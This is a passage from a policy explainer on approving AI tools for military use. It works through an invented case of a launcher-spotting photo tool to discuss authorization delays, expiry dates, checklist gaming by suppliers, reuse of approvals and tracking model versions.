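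The triggers cover changes that somebody notices, and the expiry date covers the rest, such as a slow change in how the enemy parks its launchers. If the tool kept running by default after that date, the date would be only a reminder. The brigade should schedule the retest a month ahead so that it doesn't lose a working tool because the testers are busy. An official at the Navy's installations command told GovCIO Media & Research that an authorization was often treated as an endpoint (*New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense*). Including an expiry date and a named person in the statement makes it harder to treat approval that way.

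### The case for approving quickly

An official who approves a bad tool may face an inquiry, but nobody is likely to investigate what a tool that was not approved would have found. Officials therefore have reason to ask for one more test.

Carroll argues that such delay can lead to deaths. The brief quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software had caused the deaths of a group of civilians while critical fixes were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process" (authorization to operate). This is one person's belief, and the brief's account doesn't identify the incident. The general point is still sound, because an agency that waits for an improved system keeps running the old one, with its known faults.

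Carroll searched public and internal government sources for baseline data on how long authorizations take and found none, either for the whole process or for its stages, so the size of the problem is unknown. Agencies could start measuring it by recording when each application enters and leaves each stage. Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026), one of whom used to authorize systems for the Marine Corps, write that slow approval is rarely the fault of one party and that suppliers often arrive unprepared.

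In the invented case, the effect of delaying approval is easy to estimate. Analysts who choose 400 of the 2,000 photos at random each day see about 4 of the 20 launchers. With the tool, on bare ground, they would see about 19. Over a 60-day delay, they would therefore miss about 900 photos of launchers that they would have seen with the tool.

The same arithmetic suggests that the statement's condition on snow is too strict. Suppose the tool finds only half of the launchers in snow and still marks 100 harmless photos. The analysts would examine the 10 launchers it marked and find one or two more in their random checks. That total of 11 or 12 is nearly three times as many as they would find without the tool. The tool would need to find only about 1 launcher in 20 to do as well as choosing at random. If it found none and marked hundreds of rocks, it could waste the analysts' whole day, but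 the official can prevent that by reserving 200 of the 400 examinations for unmarked photos chosen at random. The analysts would then see about two launchers a day in the worst case.

For this use, the official should therefore allow the tool in snow with that reserve, and tell the analysts not to treat unmarked photos as clear. This is reasonable because a mistake takes up only some of the analysts' time. It would not be reasonable for a tool that sends locations straight to an artillery unit, because a false mark could kill someone before anyone had looked at the photo.

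Carroll also rejects a recommendation by the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, to drop compliance checks before authorization, because a financial penalty can't undo harm such as a leak of sensitive data. The brief instead proposes letting a system with one valid authorization go into use across the services at once, if it belongs to an approved class and meets published critical controls. The proposal excludes nuclear command systems, nuclear submarines and next-generation fighters. This plan is reasonable for security evidence, but it would also spread some common mistakes about performance faster.

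### How approvals go wrong

Once a supplier knows what earns a 3, it will spend its money on that, which is useful only if the item measures something the users need. If a grade rises after the supplier delivers new documents but the error count on fresh examples stays the same, the supplier may be improving its score without improving the system. Checklists can encourage this by combining two questions in one mark. MTSI's "Yes", for example, means that a safeguard is both fully implemented and effective, but implementation is easier for a supplier to show. The remedy is to mark the two separately and leave effectiveness blank until somebody has tested it.

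Carroll proposes a stronger remedy for security. Once a system meets its critical controls, officials would stop treating the other controls as a checklist and have automated AI red teams, which imitate an enemy's attacks, test the system continuously. Suppliers would find it harder to prepare for changing attacks than for a fixed list. But the red teams' findings would be a valuable target because they would collect many systems' weaknesses in one place. The findings also would not include the number of launchers a tool misses.

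**Strong grades can hide a fatal weakness.** One sign of this is an approval memo that cites a total or an average but not the lowest grade. An official can test the scoring rule by changing the most important grade to 0 and seeing whether the tool still passes, as the launcher tool did under the total-score rule. The remedy is to set a minimum grade for each critical item and require a written reason for any waiver.

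Carroll writes that program managers and contractors often wrongly assume that another program's authorization, or a place on an approved software list, covers their own mission. An authorization applies only to particular people, processes and technology working together on a particular mission. It is a sign of this mistake when people call a system "already approved" without saying for which use, or when user accounts belong to a unit that the approval statement doesn't name.

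Reusing evidence is still worthwhile. The Department of War lists reuse of assessments among the principles of its new scheme, and in its September instruction it tells authorizing officials to accept standard security evidence from other parts of the department. The Department of Defense adds in its AI guide that reviewers should check whether the evidence meets the new use's requirements. A second brigade that wants the launcher tool could accept the first brigade's security scans within a day. It should then test the tool on a few hundred photos from its own area, which might be desert, and sign its own statement.

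An approval can remain valid after the model changes. A supplier that updates its model every month will release about 36 versions during one three-year ISO certificate. The certificate stays valid because it never covered a specific version, but a buyer may not realize that. A Pentagon authorization can also stay in force when the model changes, because it applies to the host system. To check whether the approved version is still in use, someone has to compare the version number in the software's logs with the one in the approval statement. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the logs may show only a product name that stays the same through every update.

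The contract should therefore require a version number with each result and notice before any change. The performance approval should lapse when the version changes, and the old version should stay available until the new one passes the test. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the September instruction requires software teams to keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. An agency could require the same record for the models inside the tools it buys.

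Retesting every small update in full would take more time than most desks have. The official can decide in advance which changes need only a short test, such as 100 stored photos of launchers that the supplier has never seen, and which need the full 600. A new button on the screen might need neither test. Suppliers tend to describe every change as minor, so the desk should run the short test whenever the model itself has changed, and the full test if the tool then misses launchers that the previous version found.
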